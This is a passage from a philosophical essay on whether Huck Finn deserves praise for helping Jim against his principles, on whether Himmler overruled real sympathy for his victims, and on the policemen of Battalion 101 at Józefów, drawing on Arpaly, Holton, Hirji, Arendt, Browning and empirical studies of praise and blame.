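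Harman considers several solutions. The one she finds most attractive is that Olivia responds to two facts, that the gift will make Annabelle happy and that there is no reason against giving it. Trudy doesn't care about the second. But this solution doesn't work for Huck, because there were some reasons for turning Jim in, such as the law. A full explanation of why Huck acted rightly would have to include these reasons and the fact that the harm to Jim outweighs them. It is implausible that Huck was responding to all of that.

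The puzzle makes it hard to define moral worth exactly, but it does less to weaken the case for praising Huck. Trudy's fault is that she would mistreat anyone for Annabelle's sake. Huck, by contrast, worries about what he is doing to Miss Watson, and in chapter 33 he is sorry for the two swindlers when a crowd tars and feathers them, although they had sold Jim. His guilt about Miss Watson nearly leads him to betray Jim, but it is also evidence that his concern for Jim is not an obsession.

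### Must he believe that he is doing right?

James Montmarquet argued in 2012 that Huck deserves no praise, because he lacks the belief that he should help Jim and so cannot act on it. Given his upbringing, we may not be able to blame him for lacking this belief. But someone can be blameless without deserving praise, just as a pupil whose school never taught French can fail a French exam through no fault of her own.

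Craig Taylor (2012), in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*, replied that many of our everyday moral responses to other people do not depend on any particular moral beliefs about them, and do not need to. When we steady a stranger who stumbles, we don't usually consult a belief about what we owe to strangers. Arpaly thinks that Huck helps Jim because he senses Jim's humanity, whereas Taylor thinks that Huck's sense of Jim's humanity comes from responding to him. The apology in chapter 15 fits Taylor's view well. By apologising, Huck starts treating Jim as someone to whom a white boy can owe an apology, without first working out that Jim is such a person.

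Still, someone who steadies a stranger either has no view about whether she should or assumes that she may, whereas Huck believes that he should not help Jim. Montmarquet could therefore accept that people sometimes deserve praise without having a moral belief, but deny that anyone deserves it for acting against one. This would have the strange result that a boy who had never heard an opinion about slavery would deserve praise for helping Jim purely out of friendship, while Huck, who acted from the same friendship and had much more to overcome, would not.

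Kantians have a more general reason for connecting praise with a concern for what is right. Barbara Herman, whom Arpaly quotes, says that an action with moral worth comes from an interest in its being right, so its rightness is no accident. Isserow notes in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident* that philosophers tend to count this in the Kantians' favour, because it seems that nobody can earn praise by accident. Sympathy looks less dependable, since it might have led Huck to send the note if he had felt sorrier for Miss Watson than for Jim.

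Ron's case shows that someone concerned with what is right can also do the right thing by accident, unless they have a sound idea of what is right. Arpaly can accept that a person with both the concern and the knowledge deserves praise, while holding that some other people do too. Herman does give emotions an important role in moral judgment, but Carol Freedman, in *The Morality of Huck Finn*, uses the novel to argue that Herman's account of this role is inadequate.

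Another Kantian response is that Huck does act from duty. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) argues that his actions stem from an implicit commitment to Kant's principle of humanity, which requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. This lets Kantians praise Huck, but it also implies that people can act from duty without any thought of duty, since Huck believes his duty is to do the opposite. That makes this account of Huck hard to distinguish from Arpaly's.

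### Doing right by accident

In *Trying to Act Rightly*, Zoë Johnson King (2018) defends a stricter Kantian view, arguing that people deserve praise for acting rightly only if they were trying to act rightly and succeeded. By this she means that they wanted to do whatever morality in fact required, thought about what that was, and did it because it was right. Huck comes closest to this when he sets out in the canoe to turn Jim in. By the time he lies to the slave hunters, he thinks he has given up trying to act rightly.

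Johnson King also doubts that the features that make actions right are as special as Arpaly supposes. If an action is right because it is fair, something must make it fair, perhaps that it distributes benefits and burdens on reasonable grounds, and something else must make those grounds reasonable. A person can be wrong about any of this, so someone who cares about fairness can treat people unfairly, just as someone who cares about doing right can do wrong. We therefore cannot dismiss a concern for doing right merely because it sometimes leads people with false beliefs to do wrong.

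Johnson King recommends judging motivations, beliefs and actions separately when well-meaning people are morally mistaken. If we do, we may have to say that there was something good in Huck's wish to do right even while he was paddling off to betray Jim. Arpaly would disagree, because she thinks devotion to a wrong cause does not earn praise merely because the person believes it is right.

Huck could still be praiseworthy on Arpaly's account if his action were not an accident, but Johnson King argues that it was. As Holton reports it, her argument relies on the principle that people do something accidentally if they have no idea they are doing it. If Huck has no idea that he is acting rightly, he acts rightly by accident, and accidental actions have no moral worth.

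Holton thinks this principle is too strong, and his counterexample is steering a bicycle. To turn left, cyclists first turn the handlebars briefly to the right, which leans the bicycle to the left. This is called countersteering. Most cyclists have no idea that they do it. They believe that they turn left by turning the handlebars left, but that alone would make the bicycle skid. Experienced cyclists who get on a tricycle often steer it the wrong way because they countersteer out of habit. They don't countersteer by accident, because they learned to do it, without realising, when they learned to ride, and they do it reliably whenever they need to.

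But Holton doesn't think Huck is much like the cyclist. Countersteering happens too fast for cyclists to notice, whereas Huck notices that he plans to give Jim up and that he then decides against it.

The example may support praising Huck more than this suggests. The cyclist knows that she is turning left, even though she doesn't know that she is countersteering. Similarly, Huck knows that he is protecting Jim, and does so on purpose, even if he doesn't know that he is acting rightly. Johnson King could reply that Huck therefore deserves credit for protecting Jim but not for acting rightly. It isn't clear how much this would reduce the praise he deserves, since readers mostly admire him for protecting Jim.

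### Is moral blindsight real?

Holton has a different reason for doubting Arpaly's account. People with blindsight, at least as textbooks describe it, respond to objects in front of them without being aware of seeing them. Holton says that Arpaly's Huck has "moral blindsight", because he acts for a moral reason without being aware that he is doing so. Holton thinks this must be rare, though he doesn't claim that it is impossible.

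One of Holton's reasons is that nearly everyone wants to appear moral, to themselves as well as to others. People often deceive themselves into believing that their dubious actions were fine, whereas someone with moral blindsight would act well and fail to see it. If a good reason is moving us, we have every incentive to discover it and take the credit. Holton also thinks that people who act against their principles often change the principles to fit. And Huck has plenty of evidence. He knows that he and Jim trust each other, which should give him some grounds for thinking that there is something good about protecting Jim.

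These are good reasons to expect moral blindsight to be rare, but Huck might be an exception. He has no flattering picture of himself to protect, because he thinks he was brought up to wickedness. Discovering why he helped Jim wouldn't gain him much credit with his neighbours either, since they would call him a low-down abolitionist. People may be slow to recognise a good motive in themselves when everyone they know treats it as shameful.

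If Holton is right that Huck is torn and already half recognises the moral force of his feeling for Jim, then Huck is easier to praise. He would have some idea that he was doing right, so his action would no longer count as an accident under Johnson King's principle. He still might not have been trying to do right, because someone who can't tell right from wrong in the moment may have stopped asking which is which.

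### The Jim that Huck knows

All these arguments assume that what Huck learns on the raft is a good guide to who Jim is. Sukaina Hirji (2024), in *Moral agency under oppression*, questions this. Huck must have met many enslaved people before Jim and seen them talk, laugh and suffer, without doubting what his town taught him. Only the friendship is new, and Jim's enslavement shapes it throughout. Jim is a grown man, separated from his family and on the run. Huck is a child who believes that slaves are property, could end Jim's life at any moment, and is the only friend available to him. Jim therefore has reasons to be warm towards Huck that he would not have if he were free, and it is in his interest to let Huck believe that they are equals.

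Hirji then imagines an angry, bitter Jim who refused to show Huck any care because Huck kept failing to respect him. She thinks Huck would probably not have come to see this Jim as a person worth saving. But this Jim would have been just as much a person, and betraying him would have been just as wrong. If she is right, it was partly luck that what moved Huck coincided with what made his action right.

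Hirji recognises that such comparisons can mislead. She cites Isserow's point that someone who dives into dangerous rapids to save her poodle deserves praise even if she would not have dived in for a heavier dog. But Hirji thinks Huck is more like a man who saves a white child but would not have seen a Black child as worth saving. Huck recognises Jim's humanity, but Jim is friendly, loyal and useful to white people. When Jim gives up his chance of escape to get help for the wounded Tom Sawyer, Huck calls him white inside, which he takes to be the highest compliment. Hirji gives Huck some credit and doesn't blame him for seeing no further, but she concludes that there is a limit to how impressive his achievement can be.

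Jim's calls from the raft in chapter 16 support Hirji's view. They shake Huck's resolve, and a fugitive watching his only protector paddle away had good reason to make them, whatever he felt about Huck. Chapter 15 is harder for her to explain. She says that Jim doesn't seriously challenge Huck, but in that chapter Jim tells Huck to his face that people who shame their friends are trash, and Huck apologises. Besides, when someone takes a risk for a friend, we don't usually think less of her because she wouldn't have taken it for a person who disliked her.

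Even so, her argument exposes a gap in Arpaly's. Huck might have noticed only that Jim in particular is good to him, without perceiving that Jim is a person with a claim to be free. Clarke also has a rival account of how Huck sees Jim. The less Huck has grasped about why Jim should be free, the less he deserves the credit Arpaly gives him.

### What other people think of someone like Huck

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what readers feel about Huck, and David Faraci and David Shoemaker tried to measure it. *Huck vs. JoJo* (2014) compared Huck with JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf. JoJo is the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. He grows up admiring his father and, as an adult, has people tortured on a whim with a clear conscience. Wolf thought someone with such a childhood was not responsible for what he did. In an earlier study, Faraci and Shoemaker had found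 that people blamed JoJo somewhat less than a torturer without his upbringing, but still gave him about 5 out of 7 for blame.

For the new study they invented Tom, a white man who is a proud racist and believes that he has a moral obligation to humiliate non-white people. At 25 he moves to another town, where he sees a black man fall in the street. In some versions of the story Tom spits on the man, in keeping with his beliefs. In others he goes against his beliefs and helps the man up. His childhood also varies. Either he grew up in New Orleans, learned to respect everyone equally and chose racism as an adult, or he grew up on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous and learned racism there. Each participant read one version and rated how much blame or praise Tom deserved, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). These were the average ratings:

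| What Tom learned as a child | Blame for spitting | Praise for helping |
|---|---|---|
| To respect everyone equally | 6.68 (84 people) | 4.28 (85 people) |
| That non-white people are inferior | 5.40 (84 people) | 5.40 (83 people) |

A racist upbringing lowered the average blame rating by 1.28 points but raised the average praise rating by 1.12. Faraci and Shoemaker found the increase in praise surprising. Philosophers widely assume that praise and blame work in the same way, so if a bad upbringing makes people less responsible for the harm they do, it should also make them less responsible for the good they do.

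They suggest that participants were thinking about how hard it was for Tom to see what he should do. They compare him to someone who has heard since childhood that the well-known duck-rabbit drawing shows only a duck. We would not be surprised if that person struggled to see the rabbit, and we would be impressed if they saw it quickly. In the same way, we partly excuse the Tom from the island when he fails to see past what he learned as a child, and admire him when he succeeds. This would explain both results, because his upbringing makes our judgment of him more favourable in each case.

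Faraci and Shoemaker's explanation partly resembles Arpaly's view that the more moral concern a right action requires, the less we should blame people who fail to do it. But Arpaly is concerned with how much a person cares, whereas Faraci and Shoemaker are concerned with how hard it is to recognise moral reasons.

Faraci and Shoemaker later ran the same four stories with 307 people recruited online. *Good Selves, True Selves* reports that participants again blamed the Tom from the island less for spitting. But this time he averaged only 4.9 for praise, and the paper treats the two praise ratings as roughly equal. Faraci and Shoemaker now suggest that, if this is right, difficulty may reduce blame without increasing praise. So the result that bears most directly on Huck, that people give him extra credit for overcoming his upbringing, is less secure than the result about blame.

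Participants in the second study also rated how far Tom's action expressed his true self, "the person he really is deep down inside". They thought that spitting expressed less of his true self when he had learned racism as a child, which helped to explain the pattern of praise and blame. According to the theory of the "good true self", developed by George Newman, Joshua Knobe and colleagues, people tend to believe that others are good deep down and so treat good actions as more revealing than bad ones.

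Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that this is the whole explanation. Participants gave the Tom from New Orleans about 6.6 for blame when he spat on the man and only 4.3 for praise when he helped him. If they thought he was good underneath, we would expect more praise than blame. Defenders of the theory could reply that spitting on someone is much worse than helping him up is good. Faraci and Shoemaker prefer the explanation that people give others the benefit of the doubt when something outside the person, such as a bad childhood, offers an easy excuse. An observer gives up nothing by doing this, and they suspect that participants would be less generous if they had to imagine being the man Tom spat on.

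None of this can settle whether Huck deserves praise. Unlike Huck, Tom isn't friends with the man he helps and doesn't believe he will go to hell for helping him. More importantly, the authors deliberately left Tom's motive out of the stories, but Arpaly and her critics disagree about which motives earn praise. Some participants may have imagined that Tom suddenly saw the man as an equal, and others that he acted on a passing impulse. They may also have understood the question differently. Faraci and Shoemaker complain that "blameworthy" can refer to someone's character, judgment or regard for other people, and they think the same is true of "praiseworthy".

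Even if nearly everyone would praise Huck, they might do so because they agree with his feelings. Faraci and Shoemaker describe an experiment by Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe in which participants read about Mark, an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Like Huck, he has feelings that conflict with his principles. Among liberals, 57 percent said that only Mark's feelings expressed his true self, compared with about 26 percent of conservatives. In another version, Mark was a secular humanist who approved of homosexuality but had negative feelings about same-sex couples. This time 68 percent of conservatives said the same, compared with 38 percent of liberals. People seem to decide which side of a divided person is the real one partly by which side they agree with. Modern readers agree with Huck's feelings about Jim and not with his principles,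 so they would probably see his feelings as the real Huck whether or not he had acted for the right reasons.

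## Did Himmler feel sympathy for his victims and overrule it?

Bennett thought that Heinrich Himmler, like Huck, felt sympathy that conflicted with his bad principles, but that Himmler followed his principles while Huck followed his sympathy. This contrast holds only if Himmler pitied the people he sent to their deaths. Bennett found signs of pity in a speech Himmler gave to SS generals and in the reports of a man who treated him for stomach pains. Both sources look like weaker evidence when read in full than they do in Bennett's extracts.

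### The speech at Posen

On 4 October 1943, Himmler addressed about ninety senior SS officers at Posen (Poznań) in occupied Poland. He spoke for three hours, mostly about the war and the SS, and spent about two minutes on the murder of the Jews. A recording of the speech survives.

Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, publishes a translation of those minutes as *From a Speech by Himmler before Senior SS Officers in Poznan*. Himmler first recalls 30 June 1934, when the SS shot leaders of the SA, the Nazi party's stormtroopers. He says that he and his men all shuddered, and that each knew he would do it again if ordered. Then he says he is talking about the evacuation of the Jews, and immediately replaces that euphemism with "extermination". He says most of his listeners know what it is like to see a hundred corpses side by side, or five hundred, or a thousand. He tells them that they came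 through it and, apart from some "cases of human weakness", "stayed decent", which has made them hard, and he calls it a page of glory that nobody will ever write.

Himmler then says that the SS has handed the Jews' property to the state, and that any SS man who keeps a single mark of it will die. He says they had the moral right and the duty to destroy the Jewish people, but no right to enrich themselves with even a fur, a watch or a cigarette. He says they did it out of love for their own people, and that it has not harmed their souls or characters.

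Shortly before the lines about the corpses, Himmler mocks ordinary Germans for making exceptions. He says that every party member declares that the Jews are going to be exterminated, since it is in the programme, but that 80 million "worthy" Germans then come along, each with his one decent Jew. In Himmler's telling, each of them says that the other Jews are swine but this one is first-rate. He adds that nobody who talks like this has seen the killing or had to go through with it.

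The joke contains an argument against making exceptions for people one knows. Himmler does not deny that a particular Jew might be decent. He argues that everyone who asks for an exception has the same reason, so he could not grant one without granting them all. Germany had about half a million Jews in 1933. If one German in 160 had managed to protect a different Jew, all of them would have been protected. Himmler also suggests that these Germans are not serious, because they approve of the killing in general but object when it includes someone they have met. On this view, knowing a Jew biases people's judgment, and a hard man will not let that bias sway him.

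If millions of people each find that the one Jew they know is decent, then Nazi doctrine about Jews is wrong in nearly every case that anyone has checked. Himmler instead treats these exceptions as a sign of German softness. Huck is the sort of person Himmler is mocking, since he still accepts slavery but makes an exception for the slave who is his friend.

Bennett, by contrast, thinks that a "decent fellow", in the translation he used, is someone who still has his human sympathies. On this reading, Himmler is saying that weak men make killing easy by stifling their feelings, while stronger men keep the feelings and kill anyway. As support, Bennett cites Himmler's order that executions in the camps must not harm the character of the men who carried them out. He also cites Himmler's boast that the SS had kept to a narrow path between becoming heartless ruffians who could no longer treasure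 life and becoming soft and having nervous breakdowns.

Himmler's boast is Bennett's best evidence that he felt sympathy, because someone who worries that his men will stop treasuring life presumably wants them to keep some feeling for it. But Himmler doesn't say whose lives they should treasure. The Posen speech itself is weaker evidence. When Himmler explains there how his men behaved well, he talks about stealing, and a man can refrain from stealing people's watches without feeling anything for them.

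### What the masseur reported

Bennett's other evidence comes from Felix Kersten, who treated Himmler's stomach cramps from 1939 and talked politics with him during the sessions. Bennett calls Kersten a physician, but he was trained in massage and physical therapy. Bennett took Kersten's reports from a 1965 biography of Himmler. Kersten's own book, *The Kersten Memoirs* (1994), a reprint of a 1950s English edition, gives the conversations at greater length.

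In an entry for November 1941, Himmler comes back depressed from Hitler's offices. After much questioning, he tells Kersten of a plan to destroy the Jews. By then SS units had been shooting Jewish men, women and children in the Soviet Union for months. Kersten protests that Jews have hearts just as the two of them do. Himmler replies that the Jews are behind every war and revolution and must atone for the millions of dead. He admits that they will suffer greatly, but asks what the Americans did to the Indians. He says that great nations have to step over dead bodies, and that it will be a great burden for him. He calls his situation "the old tragic conflict between will and obligation". A few days later he agrees that exterminating peoples is un-Germanic. He says Kersten may demand anything of him, even pity, but not that he protect "organized nihilism".

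Bennett calls this the language of morality, and he seems right. Like Huck in the canoe, Himmler has all his arguments on one side. What he feels on the other side is less clear. He complains that the killing will burden him and does not suit the Germanic character, but neither complaint is about the Jews. When he mentions their suffering, he concedes it and moves on.

Kersten's explanation partly overlaps with Bennett's. He says that Himmler had wanted to expel the Jews and found killing them repugnant, but did it because Hitler had decided on it, to prove that he was no backslider, and to give his rivals Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann nothing to use against him. Kersten attributes the stomach cramps to a "psychic division", a phrase that Bennett quotes. In the memoirs, the division is between a weak, ordinary, middle-class man and the merciless Germanic leader he was trying to be for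 Hitler's sake. According to Kersten, an unfavourable remark from Hitler was enough to bring on severe pain.

In his reply to Bennett, *Moral Delusion* (1981), Rodger Beehler points out that in Kersten's account, Himmler repeatedly refuses pleas for Jews by saying that the Führer would have him hanged. This suggests that Himmler was struggling with fear as much as with pity. Beehler also cites Himmler's reported complaint that Kersten massaged a life out of him with every rub, and thinks that anyone who regards Himmler as a moral zealot ought to ponder it.

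Bennett could answer that obedience was one of Himmler's principles. In Nazi Conspiracy and Aggression's *Partial Translation of Document 1919-PS* (1946), the version that American prosecutors prepared for the Nuremberg trials, Himmler tells the generals that orders must be sacred. He says that an officer who cannot answer for an order may ask his superior to excuse him, but that the superior will usually insist, or else decide that the officer has lost his nerve and retire him on a pension. So fear of Hitler and devotion to duty may have been hard to tell apart, even for Himmler. But this reply supports only the claim that he acted on principle. He could have preferred expulsion to murder for many reasons, and Bennett still has to show that pity was one of them.

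All this assumes that Kersten was telling the truth. The Washington Free Beacon's *Occupational Hazards*, a review of Ian Buruma's book *The Collaborators*, describes the memoirs as part of Kersten's painstaking effort to remake his reputation after the war. The American, Swedish, German and Dutch versions differ in emphasis, and the Swedish one conflicts with the others in places. In the Dutch version, Kersten claims to have talked Himmler out of deporting the whole Dutch population to Poland. The historian Louis de Jong later concluded that no such plan had existed and that many of Kersten's documents were forgeries.

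Kersten had some influence, though people have disputed how much. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, who wrote the introduction to the English edition, credited him with a Swedish mission that brought prisoners out of German camps in 1945. The Swedish government responded with a White Paper that credited Count Folke Bernadotte with saving 19,000 people, according to JTA's *Sweden Issues White Paper on Rescuing of Jews and Others from Nazis*. Whoever deserves the credit, the releases are weak evidence that Himmler felt pity, because Germany was losing the war by then and he had much to gain from seeming humane.

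Kersten, Himmler's masseur, claims in his memoirs that Himmler had a human side, which came out when he was in pain and which Kersten knew how to reach. Bennett's argument needs something like this to be true. But this claim also does more than any other part of the memoirs to make Kersten a hero, so it most needs support from another witness.

### Decency towards "our own blood"

Holton thinks that Bennett completely misrepresents Himmler, and his main evidence is an earlier part of the Posen speech. Bennett quotes some of that part, including Himmler's remark that he does not care whether 10,000 Russian women collapse from exhaustion while digging an anti-tank ditch, so long as they finish it for Germany. But Bennett leaves out the sentence just before his extract, in which Himmler says that an SS man must be honest, decent, loyal and comradely to "members of our own blood and ...". The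 German Historical Institute prints that sentence in *Excerpt from Himmler’s Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen*.

Himmler then says that Germans are the only people in the world who treat animals decently and that they will also take a decent attitude to "these human animals", but that worrying about them is a crime against German blood. Holton concludes that Himmler thought it criminal to feel normal human sympathy for his victims, and that there is no evidence he ever felt it. Bennett had praised Himmler, in a grim way, for not dulling his own feelings, but Holton replies that Himmler had no such feelings for his victims.

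Himmler also tells the generals how he would answer an officer who objected that making women and children dig the ditch was inhuman because it would kill them. He would call the officer a murderer of his own blood, because without the ditch German soldiers would die, and they are the sons of German mothers. Himmler is answering one appeal to pity with another, asking the officer to feel for the soldiers and their mothers instead of the women and children digging. His answer also shows that he expected some of his officers to object, so the speech is better evidence that his audience felt pity than that he did.

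Himmler shows no more consideration for the Jews, the main subject of Bennett's question, than he does in this passage for Russians and other Slavs. He compares the Jews to a bacillus. When he says that everyone shuddered, he is talking about Nazis shooting their own comrades in 1934.

If Kersten is reliable on this point, Himmler was capable of pity. In late October 1941, about two weeks before the conversation about destroying the Jews, Himmler told Kersten after a shooting party that he had often killed deer but had a bad conscience each time he looked into their dead eyes. He said that every animal had a right to live, and that after the war he would have schools teach children to love animals. Kersten asked him how he could pity deer while thousands of men were dying every day.

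Holton also responds to the point about the stomach pains, drawing on Peter Longerich's biography of Himmler. Himmler was already discussing them with his fiancée in 1928. Only her letters survive, but Longerich infers a good deal from them. Himmler did think the pains had a mental cause. He blamed his constant efforts to control himself and be "good and decent", and said he would like to be allowed to behave otherwise once in a while, as a kind of therapy.

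Kersten's memoirs agree with Longerich about when Himmler's stomach trouble began. Kersten writes that Himmler's stomach had never been sound, and that he had paratyphoid twice and dysentery twice as a child. When they met in 1939, Himmler was having attacks that lasted up to five days. The strain of organising mass murder could still have made an existing illness worse. But neither Kersten nor Longerich describes an attack brought on by pity for the victims, and without one the pains do not support Bennett's view that Himmler felt sympathy for them.

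Holton perhaps goes too far when he says that Himmler felt no sympathy for his victims at all, because an absence of evidence cannot show that. He would also need to explain reports that Himmler was visibly shaken when he watched a mass shooting near Minsk in August 1941. The reports came after the war from two SS generals, Karl Wolff and Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, who both had reasons to portray the SS as reluctant killers. Even if they were truthful, people can feel sick at the sight of a wound without feeling sorry for the person who has it. Bach-Zelewski also recalled expressing concern for the killers rather than the victims. He said he told Himmler to look at the eyes of the men in the firing squad, because they were finished for the rest of their lives.

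### Pity for the killers

The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave the best-known explanation of how concern could shift like this from the victims to the men shooting them. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her report on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, she asked how the Nazi leadership overcame the "animal pity" that normal people feel when they see physical suffering. She thought Himmler's trick was to redirect the killers' pity towards themselves. Instead of thinking about the horrible things they were doing to people, they could think about the horrible things they had to watch in the course of duty, and how heavily the task weighed on them.

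Himmler asks the generals to remember what it was like to see the corpses. He treats the dead as an ordeal for the SS and gives the generals credit for enduring it. In his account, the more the sight upset them, the greater their sacrifice and the more they have to be proud of. Two days later, also at Posen, he told a meeting of regional party leaders that he had not thought it right to kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge. In the same speech he called the Jewish question the most difficult he had faced in his life, and the killing the most difficult duty his organisation had ever had. In the National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset*, the historian Jason Dawsey observes that Himmler sympathised with the SS but showed no sympathy at all for the people it murdered.

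On Bennett's account, the killer still feels pity that inclines him to stop, and he has to overrule it on principle. If Arendt is right, his distress comes to make the killing easier, because he takes it as proof that he is a sensitive man doing something hard for the sake of others. That would explain why Himmler dwelt on the horror in front of men who had to carry on with the killing. If he had thought they were still struggling to overrule their pity for the victims, reminding them of a thousand corpses would have been a strange way to encourage them.

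Arendt nevertheless believed that Himmler himself was rather prone to the instinctive reactions he was manipulating. This gives Bennett some support, since a reaction to another person's agony fits his broad definition of sympathy, at least before the killer redirects it toward himself. But she mentions this only in passing, and her explanation works equally well if Himmler had merely noticed the reaction in his men.

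### A morality that decides whom to pity

Claudia Koonz argued in *The Nazi Conscience* (2003) that the Nazi regime offered Germans a morality in which people had obligations only to members of their own ethnic community. Well before the war, teachers, film-makers, academics and officials were training Germans to see Jews as people to whom they owed nothing. They often used a sober, respectable tone that persuaded Germans who disliked the party's cruder propaganda.

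In *Distortions of Normativity* (2011), Herlinde Pauer-Studer and David Velleman consider how perpetrators could think well of themselves. They argue that morality in the Third Reich became distorted at the level of its "social articulation", the shared practices from which people learn what general ideas such as decency or duty require in particular situations. A man who sincerely wants to be decent relies on the people around him to show him what counts as decent. An SS man who asked himself whether he had stayed decent could remember that he had never taken so much as a watch, and feel satisfied. Pauer-Studer and Velleman conclude that abstract moral reasoning is not enough to correct this distortion, since the man may reason well from what he has learned.

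They later wrote a book about Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration-camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings. One of the officers was Karl Koch, the commandant of Buchenwald, whom the SS eventually shot. Kersten mentions the same case to illustrate Himmler's severity, and quotes him as saying that anyone who causes "unnecessary suffering" puts himself outside the community. Himmler evidently did have standards and enforced them against his own men, but those standards allowed him to count the suffering of millions as necessary.

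This work supports Bennett's claim that someone like Himmler can have a real morality, however vile. It fits less well with his assumption that principle and sympathy are separate and sometimes conflict. The Nazi code covered whom people should feel sympathy for as well as what they should do. Someone whose sympathies followed the code could obey it without any struggle.

### Edwards and the pity that ought to stop

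Bennett allows that some people avoid the struggle, and his example is Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century New England theologian. Edwards taught that God condemns some people to eternal torment and that they deserve it. He reasoned that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, and that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad. He concluded that endless punishment is just right, since it is "no more than infinite". Bennett calls this morality worse than Himmler's.

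In a sermon on the fate of the wicked, Edwards says that the saints in heaven will see the damned, understand how terribly they suffer, and not be sorry for them. He gives two reasons. First, seeing other people's misery makes us enjoy our own good fortune more. Bennett remarks that Edwards seems not to notice how ugly this view of human nature is. Second, it would not be fitting for the saints to pity people whom God does not pity. The saints will know this, so their lack of pity will not show that they lack a loving spirit.

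Himmler never went as far as that second argument. He called it a crime to worry about the wrong people, which implies that his men might be tempted to. Edwards's saints feel no such temptation, because their feelings have come to match what they know to be just. According to this doctrine, a perfectly good person would feel no pity at the sight of someone in agony.

Bennett infers that ordinary human sympathies played only a small part in Edwards's life. The inference is weak, because Edwards was describing saints in glory, not himself. In the same sermon he says that people on earth have a duty to love everyone, including the wicked, and that this duty will end only in the next world. A minister who believed in hell might also describe it in frightening detail because he pitied his listeners and wanted to save them from it. The sermon does show what feelings a doctrine can require of people.

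### Four ways for sympathy to fail

Sympathy can fail to stop someone from being cruel in at least four ways. He may pity his victim, want to stop, and overrule the feeling for the sake of a principle. He may pity himself instead, mainly noticing how hard the victim's agony is to watch. He may feel sympathy only for his own group, and grieve for a German soldier's mother while caring nothing for a Russian soldier's. Or he may have no sympathy for anybody.

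These can look the same from the outside, but different things would make each person stop. Someone who is overruling his pity may give way if he gets close enough to the victim, as Huck did, and as some ordinary German policemen did when their officers told them to shoot. Closeness is less likely to stop someone who has turned his pity on himself, since a more dreadful sight only gives him more to be proud of enduring. Someone who cares only about his own group would first have to see the victim as belonging to it. A person with no sympathy at all would need some other motive, such as fear of punishment.

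The evidence best supports the view that Himmler felt sympathy only for his own group. He stated this limit as a rule, argued for it, and kept to it whenever he spoke about his victims. He also encouraged his men to pity themselves, and probably pitied himself, since he talked about his burdens to both Kersten and the party leaders. This pity is consistent with the limit, because the SS men whose ordeal moved him were of his own blood. It seems less likely that he had no sympathy at all, though the signs of wider feeling come mainly from Kersten, and his talk of German mothers may have been only rhetoric. The evidence that he pitied the Jews and overruled that pity is the weakest, because it depends on an unreliable witness, an illness that began too early to support it, and a reading of "decent" that the speech does not support.

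So Himmler is probably not the reverse of Huck. Goebbels may be a better example, if Arpaly is right about the compassion in his diaries. Bennett also suggests that some of the churchmen who had heretics tortured must have cared about them and suffered from the conflict, though he does not name any. People can overrule their sympathy for the sake of a terrible principle, and nothing Holton says about Himmler shows otherwise.

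Losing Himmler as an example does affect the advice Bennett draws from these cases. He thinks Himmler, like Huck and Edwards, would have done well to let ordinary human sympathies put pressure on his principles. That might have helped a man who pitied his victims and was fighting that pity. But if Himmler's principles had already determined whom he could feel sorry for, he could have consulted his sympathies honestly and found no conflict with his principles.

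## Does this happen outside fiction?

Huck is fictional, and Himmler, Bennett's main example from history, probably did not have the conflict that Bennett attributed to him. If no real person has ever done what Huck did, philosophers may be arguing about a kind of mind that doesn't exist. A real case must meet three conditions: the person sincerely holds a bad principle that requires a cruel act, feels sympathy for the victim that pulls the other way, and does what sympathy favours.

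People who meet some of these conditions are easy to find. A soldier who spares a prisoner because he thinks shooting him would be murder has no bad principle to overcome. Another soldier may believe he should shoot the prisoner but spare him because he can't stand the sight of blood, without feeling any sympathy for him. The first condition is the hardest to check, because it concerns what someone privately believed. Huck tells us what he believes as he makes up his mind, whereas real people have usually explained themselves years later, often to a prosecutor.

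### The policemen at Józefów

At dawn on 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp gathered the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 at the Polish village of Józefów. Most came from Hamburg, where they had been dock workers, lorry drivers, salesmen or clerks, and their average age was 39. With tears in his eyes, Trapp told them they had orders to round up the village's Jews, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. He said he didn't like the orders either. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task.

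West German investigators questioned 210 former members of the battalion in the 1960s and early 1970s. Christopher Browning's *One Day in Jozefow* (1991) uses the records to reconstruct what happened next. After a pause, one man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to hold his tongue, and ten or twelve more of the battalion's roughly 500 men then stepped forward.

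More men dropped out during the day. Some asked a sergeant for other work before the shooting began, and one told his lieutenant that he was "very weak" and could not shoot. In one company, each policeman walked into the forest beside the person he was about to kill. One man shot an old woman and could not go on. Another learned that his second victim was a German Jew, a mother from Kassel who was there with her daughter, and asked to stop. A third lasted until the fourth round, then ran into the trees and vomited. Most of the others kept shooting until dusk.

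Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992, excerpted in The Montréal Review in 2024) estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the men, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers. Most of these men said they were too weak to kill, not that they were too good to do it. One of them recalled that the officers wanted only "men" on the later hunts for Jews in hiding, and that in their eyes he was "no man". Huck says much the same about himself when he fails to give Jim up.

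The policemen's resemblance to Huck may be superficial. Browning points out that refusing to shoot could look like a reproach to everyone who stayed, and that the unit lived among a hostile population, so a man had nobody else to turn to. By calling himself weak, he avoided reproaching his comrades or challenging the regime. He might therefore have said it out of tact while privately thinking that the massacre was a crime. Huck has nobody to placate when he calls himself a coward, so we have more reason to believe that he means it.

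### What did the policemen believe?

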